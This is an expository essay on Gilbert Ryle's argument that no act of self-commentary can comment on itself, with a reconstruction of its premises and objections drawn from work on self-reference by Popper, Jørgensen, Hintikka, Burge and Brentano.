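# Ryle's argument that an act of self-commentary can never comment on itself

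## What puzzle about the word 'I' was Ryle trying to solve?

Gilbert Ryle (1900–1976) was an English philosopher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, he spent his whole academic career at Oxford, from 1924 to 1968, and edited the journal *Mind* from 1947 to 1971. In his best-known book, *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) argued that a person can comment on anything they do, including their earlier comments, but that no comment can be about itself, so at any moment at least one act has not been commented on. Ryle thought this was why people who try to grasp their own self feel that it keeps slipping away. The argument takes up about four pages at the end of a chapter on self-knowledge and answers a puzzle about the word "I". The puzzle is easier to understand after seeing the view of the mind that Ryle attacks in the rest of the chapter.

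### The official doctrine

Ryle called that view the official doctrine and traced it chiefly to Descartes. On this view everyone lives two lives at once, one bodily and one mental. Other people can watch the life of the body, which obeys the laws of mechanics. The life of the mind goes on in time but not in space, and only its owner can witness it, so everybody else has to guess at it from what the body does. Ryle's deliberately rude name for this picture was "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine", and he thought it rested on a mistake about what kind of thing a mind is. He illustrated the mistake with a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the University is. The word "University" describes how the things he has already seen fit together, so there is no further building to show him. Ryle held that talk of a person's mind similarly describes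 how parts of one ordinary life fit together.

*Rethinking Ryle*, the introduction to a later edition, likens his arguments to destruction tests, in which he uses an idea as the theory recommends until it leads to an absurdity. It is less clear whose theory he was testing. *The Concept of Mind* has no footnotes and mentions no thinker who was alive in 1949; the only twentieth-century figure in it is Freud, who had died by then. In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Dennett, whose dissertation Ryle supervised, explains that Ryle was after mistakes that lie just below the surface of reflection and that almost anybody can make. Dennett may be right, but readers still can't be sure whether any particular philosopher held the doctrine in quite the form that Ryle refutes.

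### Two supposed ways of knowing one's own mind

Under the official doctrine, people know their own minds in two ways. The first is consciousness, which is constant, so a mind cannot help being aware of what it is doing. The second is introspection, an occasional and deliberate act, a sort of looking without eyes at what is happening in the mind at the time. Holders of the doctrine took both to be free from error. Ryle attacks each separately.

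Ryle did not object to everyday uses of "conscious". A walker absorbed in an argument may be unconscious of his blistered heel, which means only that he is not paying attention to it. The philosophers' notion is much stronger. In their view, someone who wonders about a puzzle already knows that he is wondering, without a second act of attention. Mental events supposedly make themselves known, as phosphorescent seawater is visible by its own light.

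Ryle makes some brief objections to this doctrine. Nobody outside philosophy backs up a claim to remember or fear something by saying they learned it from consciousness. People also get their own states of mind wrong. They sincerely deny that they are irritated, misread their motives, and dream without knowing it. If the doctrine were right about consciousness, these mistakes would be impossible. A defender could drop the claim that consciousness is infallible, though, and still hold that people are constantly aware of their own states of mind.

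The onion-skins objection is harder to escape in that way. Suppose someone infers that each angle of an equilateral triangle is 60 degrees. The inference is about a triangle, but according to the doctrine, the person is also conscious of drawing the inference. If everything mental is conscious, they must be conscious of that consciousness too, and so on without end. The slightest thought would then involve infinitely many layers of awareness, which Ryle compares to the skins of an onion. The series can stop only if there is an outermost layer that the person is not conscious of. But then something mental is not conscious, so "conscious" can no longer be part of the definition of "mental".

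Under the doctrine, every mental act a comes with a consciousness of it, C(a). Since C(a) is also mental, it comes with its own consciousness, C(C(a)), and so on. This regress follows only if C(a) is always distinct from a. Ryle thinks they are distinct because they are about different things. For example, an inference may be about a triangle, while the consciousness of it is about the inference. Someone might reply that a single awareness takes in both the triangle and itself, so there is no regress. Ryle does not discuss that reply here, and his later argument about "I" is open to a similar one.

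Ryle's first objection to introspection is that it requires divided attention. A person who resolves to get up early, and observes the resolving while it happens, has to attend both to the plan for the morning and to their own attending to it. Ryle concedes that this is perhaps not logically fatal, since practised drivers can manage a car and a conversation together, although some would call that rapid switching to and fro. But he argues that there must be some limit to the number of acts of attention a person can perform at once, and an introspection that reaches this limit could not itself be introspected. People would have to learn of such introspections in some other way. And if they know some of their mental processes without introspecting, Ryle says, it is open to question whether their knowledge of mental processes ever comes from introspection.

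Ryle's step from "not always" to "perhaps never" is weak, and he offers it only as a question. But if we grant the limit, he has shown that introspection cannot cover everything in a mind. A defender who says that consciousness covers the rest faces the onion-skin regress again.

Ryle also objects that psychologists who relied on introspection had contradicted one another and often found just what their theories had led them to expect. If they could simply observe their own minds, he argues, they could settle whether acts of will exist as easily as whether the larder smells of onions.

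Ryle credits the last objection to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Nobody can calmly observe their own panic, since anyone calm enough to observe it is not panicking. Comte, Mill and James argued over related difficulties in the nineteenth century. People can examine panic only afterwards, yet they are no worse informed about it than about calmer states. Ryle concludes that if people can learn enough about panic by looking back on it, they could learn enough about every other state of mind the same way.

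### The log

Ryle therefore replaces introspection, which is observing what one does or feels while it happens, with retrospection, which is attending to it just afterward. He says that, much of the time, people keep "some sort of log or score" of what occupies them, and they can usually say what they have just been hearing or picturing if asked. He treats this as an ability rather than a running commentary because someone who really did recall everything would, seconds after a knock on the door, be recalling that they had just recalled that they had just recalled the knock, and would have no attention left for anything else.

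The ordinary phrase "to catch oneself" fits this account. A man catches himself humming a tune when the first few notes are already over. He can catch himself scratching in the same way, so what we find in retrospection need not be ghostly. Retrospection can also go wrong. Memories fade, and even a vivid one may leave us unsure what it is a memory of. Someone may recall yesterday's twinge perfectly and still not know whether it was compassion or guilt.

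Ryle accepts that people usually know what they are doing while they are doing it, but he takes this knowledge to be a kind of readiness. He compares it to the state of a gardener who spends the afternoon expecting rain. The gardener keeps his coat handy and leaves the watering-can in the shed, but he never has to tell himself that it is going to rain. Someone whistling a tune is likewise ready for the next bar, and ready to say what they are doing if anyone asks, though saying so would interrupt the whistling.

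Ryle holds that people assess themselves in much the same way as they assess others. A teacher finds out whether a pupil has understood an argument by seeing whether he can put it in his own words, invent examples, draw further consequences and stand up to questioning. She can use the same tests to find out whether she has understood it herself, though she will probably apply them less strictly. She has more evidence in her own case, because she hears her own silent talk and is always present when she makes excuses, but it is hard for her to be neutral about herself. Ryle concludes that self-knowledge and knowledge of other people are approximately on a par, with differences of degree, some of which favour the outsider.

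Philosophers still dispute this claim. Dougherty's annotated bibliography, *Gilbert Ryle*, lists Quassim Cassam's *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014) as a broadly Rylean defence of it. The bibliography also lists an opponent, Yair Levy, who holds that self-understanding is unique and that the psychological research often cited in Ryle's favour does not support him.

The parity between self-knowledge and knowledge of others seems most convincing for traits and abilities, such as conceit or skill at long division, and least convincing for moods and pains. Nobody reviews the evidence before saying "I feel depressed". Ryle's answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that the remark is ordinarily an avowal, something a depressed person is in the mood to say, rather than a report. A listener may doubt that it is sincere, but it would be odd to ask the speaker how they know.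 Ryle thought this explained why people have the last word on their own feelings, but to many later philosophers it has seemed to need explaining itself.

How much of the official doctrine survived Ryle's criticism is a matter of opinion. Dennett quotes the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who judged in 1970 that Ryle had curtailed the ghost's movements but that "it still walks". This question matters less to the puzzle about "I" than one might expect, because Ryle did not think every such puzzle came from the doctrine.

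### The child's question

The puzzle also arises for children who have no theory of the mind. Ryle imagines a child, like the boy in Kipling's novel *Kim*, who asks himself for the first time, "Who or what am I?" He knows his surname, age, sex, nationality and position in his class at school, but he feels that "I" stands for something further in the background, important and unique, that these facts leave out. "You" and "she" don't puzzle him in this way. The harder he tries to identify what "I" stands for, the less he succeeds. Ryle compares him to someone trying to jump on the shadow of his own head, which is never far away but moves whenever he does.

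Ryle reports that Hume tried to sketch all the items of his experience and found nothing that answered to the word "I", yet still suspected that he had left out something important. Other theorists have wondered whether to include the self that knows among the things it can know. Leaving it out makes it a mystery about which they can say nothing useful, but including it seems like counting a fishing-net among the fish it has caught. Ryle calls this predicament the "systematic elusiveness" of "I".

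### Index words

Ryle thinks some of the trouble comes from asking what "I" names, as "Fido" names a dog. Because "I" is not on any public register of names, people half suppose that it must name someone else, hidden behind or inside the person with the ordinary surname. Ryle replies that "I" is not a name but what he calls an index word, whose reference depends on who utters it, or when, or where. In "the train is now going over the bridge", "now" indicates the moment at which the speaker says it, and nobody supposes that it names a special moment. Similarly, "I" indicates the person who says or writes it. When Gilbert Ryle uses it, it indicates the man named Gilbert Ryle, not a second person.

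The word "I" has more than one use, which can suggest that a person contains more than one being. One could replace "myself" with "my body" in "I am warming myself before the fire", but it would make no sense to replace "I" that way in "I am annoyed". A driver says "I collided with the pillar-box" when his car hit it. In "I caught myself just beginning to dream", one "I" seems to be on watch while another dozes. Preachers and some philosophers have concluded that a person is a kind of committee. Ryle objects that this only multiplies the persons. Being able to catch oneself dreaming or tell oneself a story is part of what makes someone a person, and assigning the two roles to two smaller people explains nothing. Both pronouns indicate one individual, in different senses. Ordinary names can work similarly, as when one says that after her wedding Miss Jones will no longer be Miss Jones.

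Treating "I" as an index word removes one bad reason for believing in an extra being behind the word. It does not prove that there is no such being, since a thing can exist without a pronoun to name it. It also does little to explain why "I" seems elusive to the child, since "you" is an index word too and nobody finds it elusive. Ryle notes that "I" always indicates the same person when a given speaker uses it, whereas "you" indicates whoever is being addressed, and he finds "now" somewhat inescapable in the way "I" is. This explains the feeling that one can never get away from "I", but not the child's complaint that he can never get to it. To explain that complaint, Ryle turns to the things people do about their own actions, as when a singing-master tries to mock every note he sings, including the mocking notes.

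## How does Ryle's argument run?

### Acts about other acts

Nobody can retaliate, applaud, reply, spy or cross-examine unless somebody else does something, or at least seems to. A barrister needs a witness who gives evidence, and a dramatic critic needs people on a stage. Ryle calls these higher-order actions, meaning actions whose descriptions obliquely mention other actions.

Suppose Richard Roe makes a speech and John Doe mocks it. We can't describe Doe's mockery without mentioning the speech, or whatever Doe took the speech to be, but we can describe the speech without mentioning Doe. Ryle means only this one-way dependence when he says that Doe's act is of a higher order than Roe's. Detecting, reporting, copying or exploiting what Roe did would be higher-order acts for the same reason.

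Ryle does not use "higher" as praise. Blackmailing a deserter is of a higher order than deserting, and remembering a kindness is of a higher order than doing it, though no nobler. In later work Ryle also spoke of a "sophistication ladder". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that scoring a goal is well above kicking a ball between two posts on this ladder. But a player may do both with one kick, whereas the orders in *The Concept of Mind* rank one act against another.

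A higher-order act need not change the lower-order act it is about. Historians comment on Waterloo without altering how Napoleon fought it. The lower-order act need not even have happened. In one of Ryle's examples, a child applauds a man's skill in pretending to be asleep when the man has really fallen asleep, and the child is still applauding a pretence. The lower-order act may also lie in the future. Someone who bribes a voter has in mind a vote that may never take place, so a description of the bribe refers to the vote with "that you shall vote for me" rather than "because you did vote".

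Commenting in words is only one kind of higher-order act, and Ryle denies that it comes before the others. Saying that a mimic first describes a person's gestures to himself and then acts out the description would not explain what makes mimicry a higher-order act, because the silent description would itself be one. Mimicry differs from accidental duplication because the mimic knows what the gestures were and uses that knowledge in making his own. This matters for the later argument about "I", which covers ridicule, advice and self-discipline as well as description. Someone who laughed at himself instead of trying to describe himself would run into the same difficulty.

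### How a child learns to do this to himself

Ryle says that nobody performs higher-order acts by instinct. Children learn them with other people, by haggling, obeying and giving orders, and making jokes against others and seeing some of the jokes against themselves. At a certain stage, a child finds that he can play both parts. He has told stories and listened to them, and now he tells them to himself. He has caught others being insincere, and they have caught him, so he begins to look out for his own insincerities. He gives himself orders and sometimes obeys them, even reluctantly. By adolescence he treats himself much as adults treat the young, and people say he is growing up.

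Ryle presents this story as common knowledge about children and cites no research for it. It supports his view that people know themselves in roughly the way they know others, since it treats self-commentary as an ordinary social skill with one person in both roles. It also explains why people's reports on themselves can be as biased as their reports on their neighbours, and why telling oneself to get up may work no better than telling someone else. The argument about "I" does not depend on the story, though. If children learned to mock themselves before they mocked anyone else, a piece of mockery would still be about some act.

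When a person directs an act at himself, another act can be about that one. A man who drops a plate and laughs at himself can then apologise for laughing, reproach himself for apologising, and record the reproach in his diary. Most people stop after a step or two, but nothing compels them to. Ryle concludes that no act is of the highest order, because "for any operation of any order there can be operations of a higher order". On this argument, no one has an inner judge whose verdicts are beyond criticism, because giving a verdict is an act and other acts can be about it.

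### What a commentary leaves out

Ryle's argument about "I" starts from the case of someone describing what she has just done. Her description is a higher-order act performed on the earlier act. The earlier act may also have been a comment, but it is not the comment she is making now. Ryle states the general principle: "A higher order action cannot be the action upon which it is performed." Her commentary on her own acts therefore omits at least one of them, the commentary itself, and only a further commentary can comment on it.

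Ryle says that self-commentary, self-ridicule and self-admonition are "logically condemned to eternal penultimacy". However promptly a person reviews what she does, the review is itself her latest act, so it can cover only the acts up to the penultimate one, the act just before it. By "logically" he means that more skill, honesty or concentration would not help her.

Ryle adds that what one comment leaves out may be the subject of the next. He needs this addition because, if he had shown only that something always escapes comment, a believer in the Ghost in the Machine could have welcomed the result and said that what escapes is the ghost.

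### The singing-master

Ryle's main illustration is a singing-master who criticises a pupil by parodying each word the pupil sings. If the pupil sings slowly enough, the master can parody each word before the next one comes. Then, in a humble mood, the master decides to parody every sound he himself makes, including the parodies. With notes in place of words, his performance goes like this.

| Moment | What he sings | Notes he has parodied so far | Note still without a parody |
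|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The opening note of a song | None | Note 1 |
| 2 | A parody of note 1 | Note 1 | Note 2 |
| 3 | A parody of note 2 | Notes 1 and 2 | Note 3 |
| 4 | A parody of note 3 | Notes 1 to 3 | Note 4 |
| 5 | A parody of note 4 | Notes 1 to 4 | Note 5 |

Ryle's singing master tries to parody every note he sings, including the parodies. He never reaches the second note of his song, because every sound he makes after the first is a parody of the one before. There is always exactly one note he has not yet parodied, though that note keeps changing.

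Singing faster does not help him. At one note a second he sings 60 notes in a minute and parodies 59 of them. At ten notes a second he sings 600 and parodies 599. Each parody now comes a tenth of a second after its note instead of a full second, but the last note still has no parody. Parodying several notes at once would not help either. If he sang four ordinary notes and then a fifth that mocked all four, the fifth would have no parody.

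The singing master had no such trouble with the pupil, because his parodies were not among the pupil's notes. The difficulty arises only when he must also parody his own parodies.

Ryle says that the master eventually parodies every word he sings. Strictly, this is true only if the master never stops. If he stops, the last word he sang has no parody, though the pupil could easily supply one.

### The reviewer, the diarist, the finger and the missile

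Ryle's example of the book reviewer shows that the difficulty arises even when different people do the commenting. One critic reviews a book, another criticises the reviews of it, and a third criticises that criticism. Each can have unlimited time and the printed text in front of them. Ryle says that an editor with enough patience could publish a review of any order, but that "at no stage would all the reviews have received critical notices". So fading memory, divided attention and vanity cannot explain why the latest review has no notice.

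The diarist is again a single person, who now wants a complete record of what she does. An entry she writes at nine o'clock may report everything she did up to then, but it leaves out the writing of that entry. She can record that in another entry, but then she will have done one more thing that needs recording. Her diary can therefore cover all of last year, as long as she finishes writing it this year.

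Ryle's examples of the finger and the missile involve no series. A person can point an index finger at anything else, and other people can point at that finger, but Ryle says it cannot point at itself. He uses this comparison to explain why other people may be able to foresee a person's next move when that person cannot. A missile is meant to hit something, not to describe it, and it cannot be its own target, though people can throw other things at it.

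The comparisons with the index finger and the missile support less of the argument than the singing-master does. They illustrate the claim that nothing is its own target, but not that targets and the things aimed at them form a one-way series, since two index fingers can point at each other and two missiles can collide head-on. Fingers and missiles are also physical objects, and what a finger can point at depends partly on how it bends, whereas the singing-master's predicament does not depend on his anatomy.

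Ryle then returns to the pronoun "I". When a woman describes what she did yesterday or what her brother did, her describing is not one of the acts she is describing, so nothing prevents the description from being complete. But when she tries to describe everything she has done up to this moment, her describing is one of the acts she must describe. Of the person who concentrates on catching his own self, Ryle writes, "His quarry was the hunter." He thinks this overlap is why today's self seems to slip away when yesterday's self and other people do not, a difference that treating "I" as an index word did not explain.

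The same account covers the remark "I was laughing at myself for being butter-fingered". Ryle counts three acts by one person here: the fumble, the laugh at the fumble, and the remark about the laugh. Each act is of a higher order than the one before.

### A reconstruction

Ryle gives the argument in a few sentences and several examples, and never lists his premises. The reconstruction below is more explicit than his text. It uses "is about" for the relation between a higher-order act and its lower-order act, whether the higher-order act is a report, a parody or a rebuke. Ryle had distinguished several senses of "about" in a short 1933 paper, but according to Dougherty's bibliography, he set aside the question of what it is to think or know about something. Here the Doe and Roe test has to serve as the definition of "is about".

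The argument needs three premises:

- Non-identity: no act is about itself.
- Ordering: acts never form a loop, such as one in which A is about B, B is about C, and C is about A.
- Finiteness: by any given moment, people have performed only finitely many acts.

It follows that, at any moment after the first act, there is at least one act that no act so far is about.

To prove it, we pick any act from the collection and ask whether anything in the collection is about it. If nothing is, we have found the act we wanted. Otherwise, we move to an act that is about it and ask again. Each move takes us to a new act, because returning to an earlier one would mean that some acts form a loop or that an act is about itself. With n acts in the collection, we can therefore make at most n − 1 moves, and we can stop only at an act that nothing in the collection is about. If the singing-master has got as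 far as note 5, a search that starts from his first note goes through notes 2, 3 and 4 and stops at note 5.

Each premise is needed, since dropping any one of them allows a case in which every act has an act about it.

Without non-identity, the premise that a commentary is distinct from the act it comments on, a single act could be a complete self-commentary. For example, if a diarist had done nothing except write one entry, and that entry recorded its own writing, the diary would be complete.

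Without ordering, two acts would be enough for every act to receive a commentary without any act commenting on itself. For example, two critics could exchange drafts, each reviewing the other's review, and publish both pieces in the same issue.

If the number of notes is not finite, every note can have a parody. Suppose a singer takes half a second over his first note, a quarter over the parody of it, an eighth over the parody of that, and so on. After one second he has sung infinitely many notes, and each has a parody because there was no last note. Nobody could sing like this, but the example shows that Ryle's remark about speed relies on the singer getting through only finitely many notes. Going faster makes no difference to any such singer.

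The proof does not establish how many acts lack a comment, though in ordinary life most do. It also does not show that the act without a comment is the latest one. Suppose that on Monday a man orders himself to write an apology, and on Tuesday he writes it. If the order is about the writing, then the later act has an act about it and the earlier one does not. To show that the latest act always lacks a comment, as the word "penultimacy" suggests, we must add that the acts are only about earlier acts. That is true of reviews, diary entries and parodies, but not of bribes or resolutions.

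### Where the premises come from

Ryle states the non-identity premise and repeats it for particular cases, as when he says that a word cannot be a parody of itself. He hardly argues for it. His test may seem to support it, but the test shows only that no act is of a higher order than itself. If an act were, a description of it would have to mention it and also would not have to, which is a contradiction. Someone who thinks that an act can be about itself will reply that such an act is about something of its own order, which the test does not rule out.

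The test also provides much of the support for the ordering premise, because it requires the dependence between Doe's act and Roe's to run one way. But the test compares only two acts at a time, so by itself it does not exclude a ring of three acts, each depending on the next. Ryle's numbering of reviews does exclude such a ring. If a review always has a higher number than the reviews it discusses, a review in a ring would need a number higher than its own.

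One of Ryle's examples fits the ordering premise badly. He says that nobody can behave as a customer unless somebody behaves as a seller, but describing selling also requires mentioning a buyer. By his definition both acts are higher-order, but by his test neither is of a higher order than the other. Ryle could reply that a sale is one transaction between two people, not two acts whose descriptions depend on each other.

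Conversation is a harder case for Ryle. He says that a speaker talks so that the listener will understand, and what the listener understands is the speaker's talk, so each act seems to be about the other. Perhaps the speaker intends only that the listener understand somehow, and does not have in mind the particular act of understanding that follows. Comments on past acts seldom raise this difficulty, because people mostly act without thinking of the comments they will make afterwards.

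Ryle never states the finiteness premise, but he relies on it when he says that at any given moment the singing-master has uttered one noise that he has yet to mimic. His earlier remarks about the knock on the door and the limit on simultaneous acts of attention give the premise some support. That limit does not quite establish it, since a person might perform acts one at a time but ever more quickly, like the impossible singer. We also have to assume that every act takes at least some minimum time, which seems safe enough for people.

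Notes and reviews are easy to count, but thoughts are harder. In a late paper not published until 2000, according to Dougherty's bibliography, Ryle treated mental acts as courses of action, in which someone pursues a higher-order purpose through particular acts over time. On that view, it may be unclear how many mental acts a person has performed by noon, but it would be odd to say infinitely many.

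### Every act, but never all of them

Ryle holds that any act can be reviewed, but that there must always be some act that has not yet been reviewed. These claims are consistent, as a game of musical chairs shows. With ten children and nine chairs, any child can get a seat, but all ten cannot be seated at once.

Ryle accepts that any act can be commented on by another act, but he denies that there could be a moment by which every act so far has been commented on. The proof rules out such a moment without implying that any particular act is beyond comment. "Can" here means only that logic doesn't rule out a comment on the act. A diarist who dies after writing her last entry will never record writing it, but her biographer may.

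The argument supports the claim that at every moment some act is without a comment, though it may be a different act each time. This is easily confused with the stronger claim that one particular act remains without a comment at every moment, which is what one would need to find an inner self that nobody could ever examine. The singing-master's notes show why the stronger claim does not follow. Note 4 has no parody at the fourth moment, and note 5 has none at the fifth, but he can eventually parody any given note.

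## Can an act be about itself after all?

The non-identity premise seems to have easy counterexamples. A tourist addressed in French may reply, "I am now speaking English," and the speaking she describes is her saying of that very sentence. A diarist writes, "At eleven I wrote this entry." A comedian says, "This is the worst joke I shall tell tonight", although Ryle denied that an act of ridicule could be its own butt.

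General remarks cause more trouble, because a single remark can cover every act, including itself. Suppose the diarist ends her day with "I wrote all of today's entries, including this one, in pencil." She has said very little about each entry, but she has said something about all of them, and the proof in the previous section depends only on whether some act is about each entry.

### Explaining the examples away

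Ryle's own account of index words makes these examples hard to dismiss. Besides "now" and "I", Ryle mentions "this page", which indicates the page on which "this" appears. So "this entry" can indicate the entry in which it appears. Similarly, a tourist who says "I am now speaking" indicates herself and the moment of that remark.

The tourist may be describing a longer stretch of talk that includes her remark, but she need not be. If she had said nothing else all day, her remark would still be true, and only the remark itself would make it true. Ryle says that when a person describes what she is now doing, the step she describes is not itself one of commenting, "save per accidens", or except by coincidence. But he then denies that it can ever be the same piece of commenting, so his exception does not cover a remark that describes itself.

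Or perhaps there are two acts, one of producing English words and one of making a statement about them. That would save the premise, but Ryle can't easily say it, because he denies that mimicry takes two acts. He also wrote *The Concept of Mind* to discredit the idea that intelligent speech is an outward performance with an inner one behind it.

Ryle never says how to count acts, and some cases depend on how we count them. If someone says, "The meeting is on Tuesday, sorry, Wednesday", either one act corrected itself or a later act corrected an earlier one. Dividing the sentence into two acts fits Ryle's argument, because the correction comes after the slip. But we can't divide "I am now speaking English" that way, because it is about the language of all its words, including the ones that do the describing.

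### The missing "namely"

Ryle discussed self-referring sentences in *Heterologicality*, a short paper in the 1950–51 volume of the journal *Analysis*. Bartlett (1992) reprinted it in *Reflexivity* with other papers on self-reference. Ryle's paper mainly concerns a puzzle about adjectives that describe words. Some have the property they stand for. "English" is an English word, and "polysyllabic" has many syllables. Others, such as "French" and "monosyllabic", lack the property they stand for, and logicians call these heterological. The puzzle is whether "heterological" is itself heterological. If it is, it has the property it stands for, so it isn't. If it isn't, it lacks that property, so it is.

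Ryle thinks the question is improper. When we call "obsolete" heterological, we mean that it lacks a particular property for which it stands, namely that of having gone out of use. He calls the "namely" clause a namely-rider. The speaker needn't know what the rider is, but there has to be one. I can know that I will die on some day of the week without knowing which, but it must be a particular day. When we call "heterological" itself heterological, we can never complete the rider. The property it supposedly lacks is that of lacking the property it stands for, so we have to ask again which property that is, and we never reach an ordinary one such as being French or having many syllables.

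Ryle treats the Liar paradox similarly. Someone who says "That statement is false" must be able to say which statement she means, by adding a rider such as "namely, that today is Tuesday". If she says "The current statement is false" about that very statement, the rider can only be "namely, that the current statement is false", which needs a rider of its own. "The brackets are never closed", as Ryle puts it. She has not yet stated anything that could be true or false, so there is no paradox.

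Ryle allows some self-reference. In *Heterologicality* he accepts that a word can have the property it stands for, and he jokes that "written" applied to itself in his manuscript but no longer does in print. His test is whether anyone could supply the missing clause. The tourist's remark passes because her hearer can identify the words by repeating them, and can hear that they are English before deciding whether what she said is true. The Liar fails because nobody can decide whether a statement is false without first knowing what the statement is, and in this case there is no statement to know.

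Ryle's examples suggest a rule, though he does not state it. A remark can be about features it has regardless of what it claims, such as its language, length, loudness or handwriting. It goes wrong when it is only about whether its own claim is true. The order "Obey this order" is empty for the same reason, since it gives the hearer nothing to do. The comedian's line is a harder case because people laugh at it even though it contains no joke apart from the announcement that the joke is bad.

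So *Heterologicality* supports the non-identity premise less than one might expect. The paper excludes remarks that have no content apart from themselves, but the tourist's remark has other content.

One could try to avoid Ryle's test by saying "This utterance says something false." Here "this utterance" refers to the sounds the speaker has made. But Ryle can ask for the rider that specifies the "something". We often accept "Something he said was false" from a person who can't tell us what it was, but only because we assume that he said some particular thing.

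Slater, in *Namely-Riders*, builds on Ryle's analysis but reaches a stranger conclusion. He thinks the Liar's sentence has more than one meaning. Suppose the only sentence in a book is "Everything said in this book is false." If everything said in the book were false, the sentence would be true, so something said in the book must be true. But then what the sentence appears to say is false, so the book seems to say at least two things. The logician Arthur Prior was at first puzzled that logic could apparently prove the existence of a second sentence in a book. Slater replies that there is one sentence with two meanings. We can list the meanings of an ordinary ambiguous word such as "bank", but he says that in some cases, including this one, nobody can state the different meanings. That seems hard to accept when we could say, with Ryle, that the author has not said anything. Slater does not,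 however, need to deny that a sentence can refer to itself.

The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen did deny it, in a 1953 paper that Bartlett also reprinted. He held that no sentence and no act of consciousness is ever about itself, and he cited Ryle's view that introspection is always retrospection. One of his arguments is that a relation needs two terms, so nothing can be related to itself. This argument is too strong, since it would also imply that a man cannot shave himself. Jørgensen accepts that on his view even identity is not a relation.

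Jørgensen's other argument is about time, and is closer to Ryle's. A sentence is not a sentence until the speaker finishes it, so until then there is nothing for it to be about. Jørgensen compares this to drawing a complete map of England in England. The map-maker need not include a map of the map, because there is no finished map to include while he is still drawing. Once he finishes, he can draw another. But this argument assumes that people can refer only to what already exists, and Ryle himself says that someone who bribes a voter has in mind a vote not yet cast. A speaker can likewise refer to a sentence that she is about to finish. Jørgensen also has to call "This sentence consists of six words" meaningless, although anyone can count its six words.

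### Popper's dialogue

A year later, the philosopher Karl Popper (1954) defended self-reference in *Self-Reference and Meaning in Ordinary Language*, a dialogue in which the young mathematician Theaetetus tries out examples on Socrates. Theaetetus's opponents are unnamed philosophers who hold that a properly constructed statement cannot refer to itself, which is Jørgensen's position but not quite Ryle's.

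In the best example, Theaetetus mumbles that he is speaking too softly for Socrates to make out what he is saying, and Socrates asks him to repeat it. The remark was true, but it would have been false if Socrates had had better hearing or if Theaetetus had spoken the same words loudly. So the remark is about the particular act of making it, and it gives information about that act. It is hard to see how Ryle could deny this.

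Popper opens with a different kind of example, in which two utterances are about each other. Theaetetus warns Socrates that his next question will be extraordinary, then asks, "What did I say between your last two interruptions, Socrates?" Socrates understands both. This is a counterexample to the ordering premise, because if Theaetetus had performed no other acts, each of his acts would have had an act about it. It does not challenge the non-identity premise, since neither utterance is directly about itself.

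Ryle could exclude such loops by considering only comments on earlier acts. The non-identity premise would also follow, because no act is earlier than itself. But this restriction would leave out counterexamples such as the tourist, who does not comment on an earlier act. Ryle himself wanted his argument to cover people who describe what they are doing now.

Popper also uses a loop to recreate the Liar paradox. Theaetetus says that his next assertion will be true, and then that his last assertion was untrue. A ban on sentences that refer directly to themselves would not prevent the paradox. But Ryle's treatment still works because the "namely" riders never end here either: the next assertion, namely that the last assertion, namely that the next assertion, and so on.

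Popper then argues that calling the Liar's sentence meaningless does not help. Let U name the sentence "U is false". If U is meaningless, it isn't false, so the sentence "U is false" is false. But that sentence is U, so U is false and therefore meaningful. Ryle would have to resist the step from "U isn't false" to "'U is false' is false". He could say that words that make no statement don't make a false one. He might then have to accept that words which say nothing when the Liar uses them can make sense when a bystander uses them about her. That seems tolerable for Ryle, since he thinks of comments as things people do.

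Theaetetus also claims he can prove that "What I am now saying is meaningful" is true, and Socrates supplies the proof. If the utterance were meaningless, what Theaetetus said would be false, but only a meaningful utterance can be false. Ryle can again answer that if Theaetetus said nothing, he said nothing false. Popper's argument is stronger when Theaetetus explains that by "meaningful" he means something like "grammatically well formed". We can check whether an expression is well formed without knowing whether it is true, so by the rule suggested above, a sentence can harmlessly be about its own grammar. Popper adds that the logician Kurt Gödel found a way to translate "This expression is a well-formed formula" into a provable statement of arithmetic.

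### Acts that make themselves true

Some remarks seem not only to refer to themselves but also to show, by being uttered, that they are true or false. In his 1962 article *Cogito, Ergo Sum: Inference or Performance?*, the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka asked why Descartes could not doubt "I exist". A short note in *Mind*, *Professor Hintikka on Descartes’ “Cogito”* (1972), explains his notion of a self-defeating sentence, such as "I do not exist", which a person shows to be false by uttering it. "Gilbert Ryle does not exist" would have been self-defeating if Ryle had said it but not if anyone else had, so the defect comes from a person's saying the words, not from the words alone. "I exist" is self-verifying in the same way, and on Hintikka's account that is how Descartes became certain of it.

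Descartes made the odd remark that if he had stopped thinking for an instant, he would have had no reason to believe that he existed in that instant. Hintikka thought this was because the cogito is a performance, which supplies its evidence only while it lasts. He later added that it could also be an inference.

"I exist" is about the speaker, not about itself. It mentions no act, so by Ryle's definition it isn't even a higher-order act. An act can therefore make itself true without being about itself. "I am now speaking" is a better counterexample to the premise, because it both mentions the speaking and makes itself true.

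Tyler Burge, an American philosopher, found a similar case in thought. His 1988 paper *Individualism and Self-Knowledge* defends the view that what people think depends partly on their surroundings. This seemed to imply that they would have to investigate their surroundings to find out what they were thinking. Burge replied that in the simplest cases they can't be wrong about what they are thinking. Suppose someone thinks, "I am thinking, with this very thought, that writing requires concentration." To think this, she has to think that writing requires concentration. Whatever in her surroundings helps to determine the content of that thought also determines the content of her thought about it. For Burge, she thinks that writing requires concentration and thinks about that thought in a single mental act.

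If Burge is right, the non-identity premise is false of thoughts as well as remarks. However, the knowledge he describes covers only what a person is thinking now. If she thinks that a moment ago she was wondering about the weather, or that she is not angry with her brother, she may be mistaken, because having the thought does not make it true. She can also know that she is thinking that writing requires concentration without knowing whether it does, or whether she was thinking carefully.

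Part of Ryle's point also holds in Burge's example. The woman reports that she is thinking about writing, but she doesn't report that she is reporting it. She could add that by thinking "I am thinking that I am thinking that writing requires concentration", but then she would leave this further act of reporting unreported. She refers to her whole thought with the words "this very thought", but she describes only part of it.

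### Brentano's single act

The first section of this reference left open whether one awareness could be of both a triangle and itself. The German philosopher Franz Brentano argued for something like this in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* in 1874. He said that when a person hears a tone, the primary object of her act is the tone and its secondary object is the hearing.

Brentano held that people are conscious of all their mental acts, so he had to answer the regress that Ryle later used in the onion-skins objection. Ryle took the regress to show that some mental acts are not conscious. Brentano concluded instead that hearing and the consciousness of hearing are one act, so no second act starts the regress.

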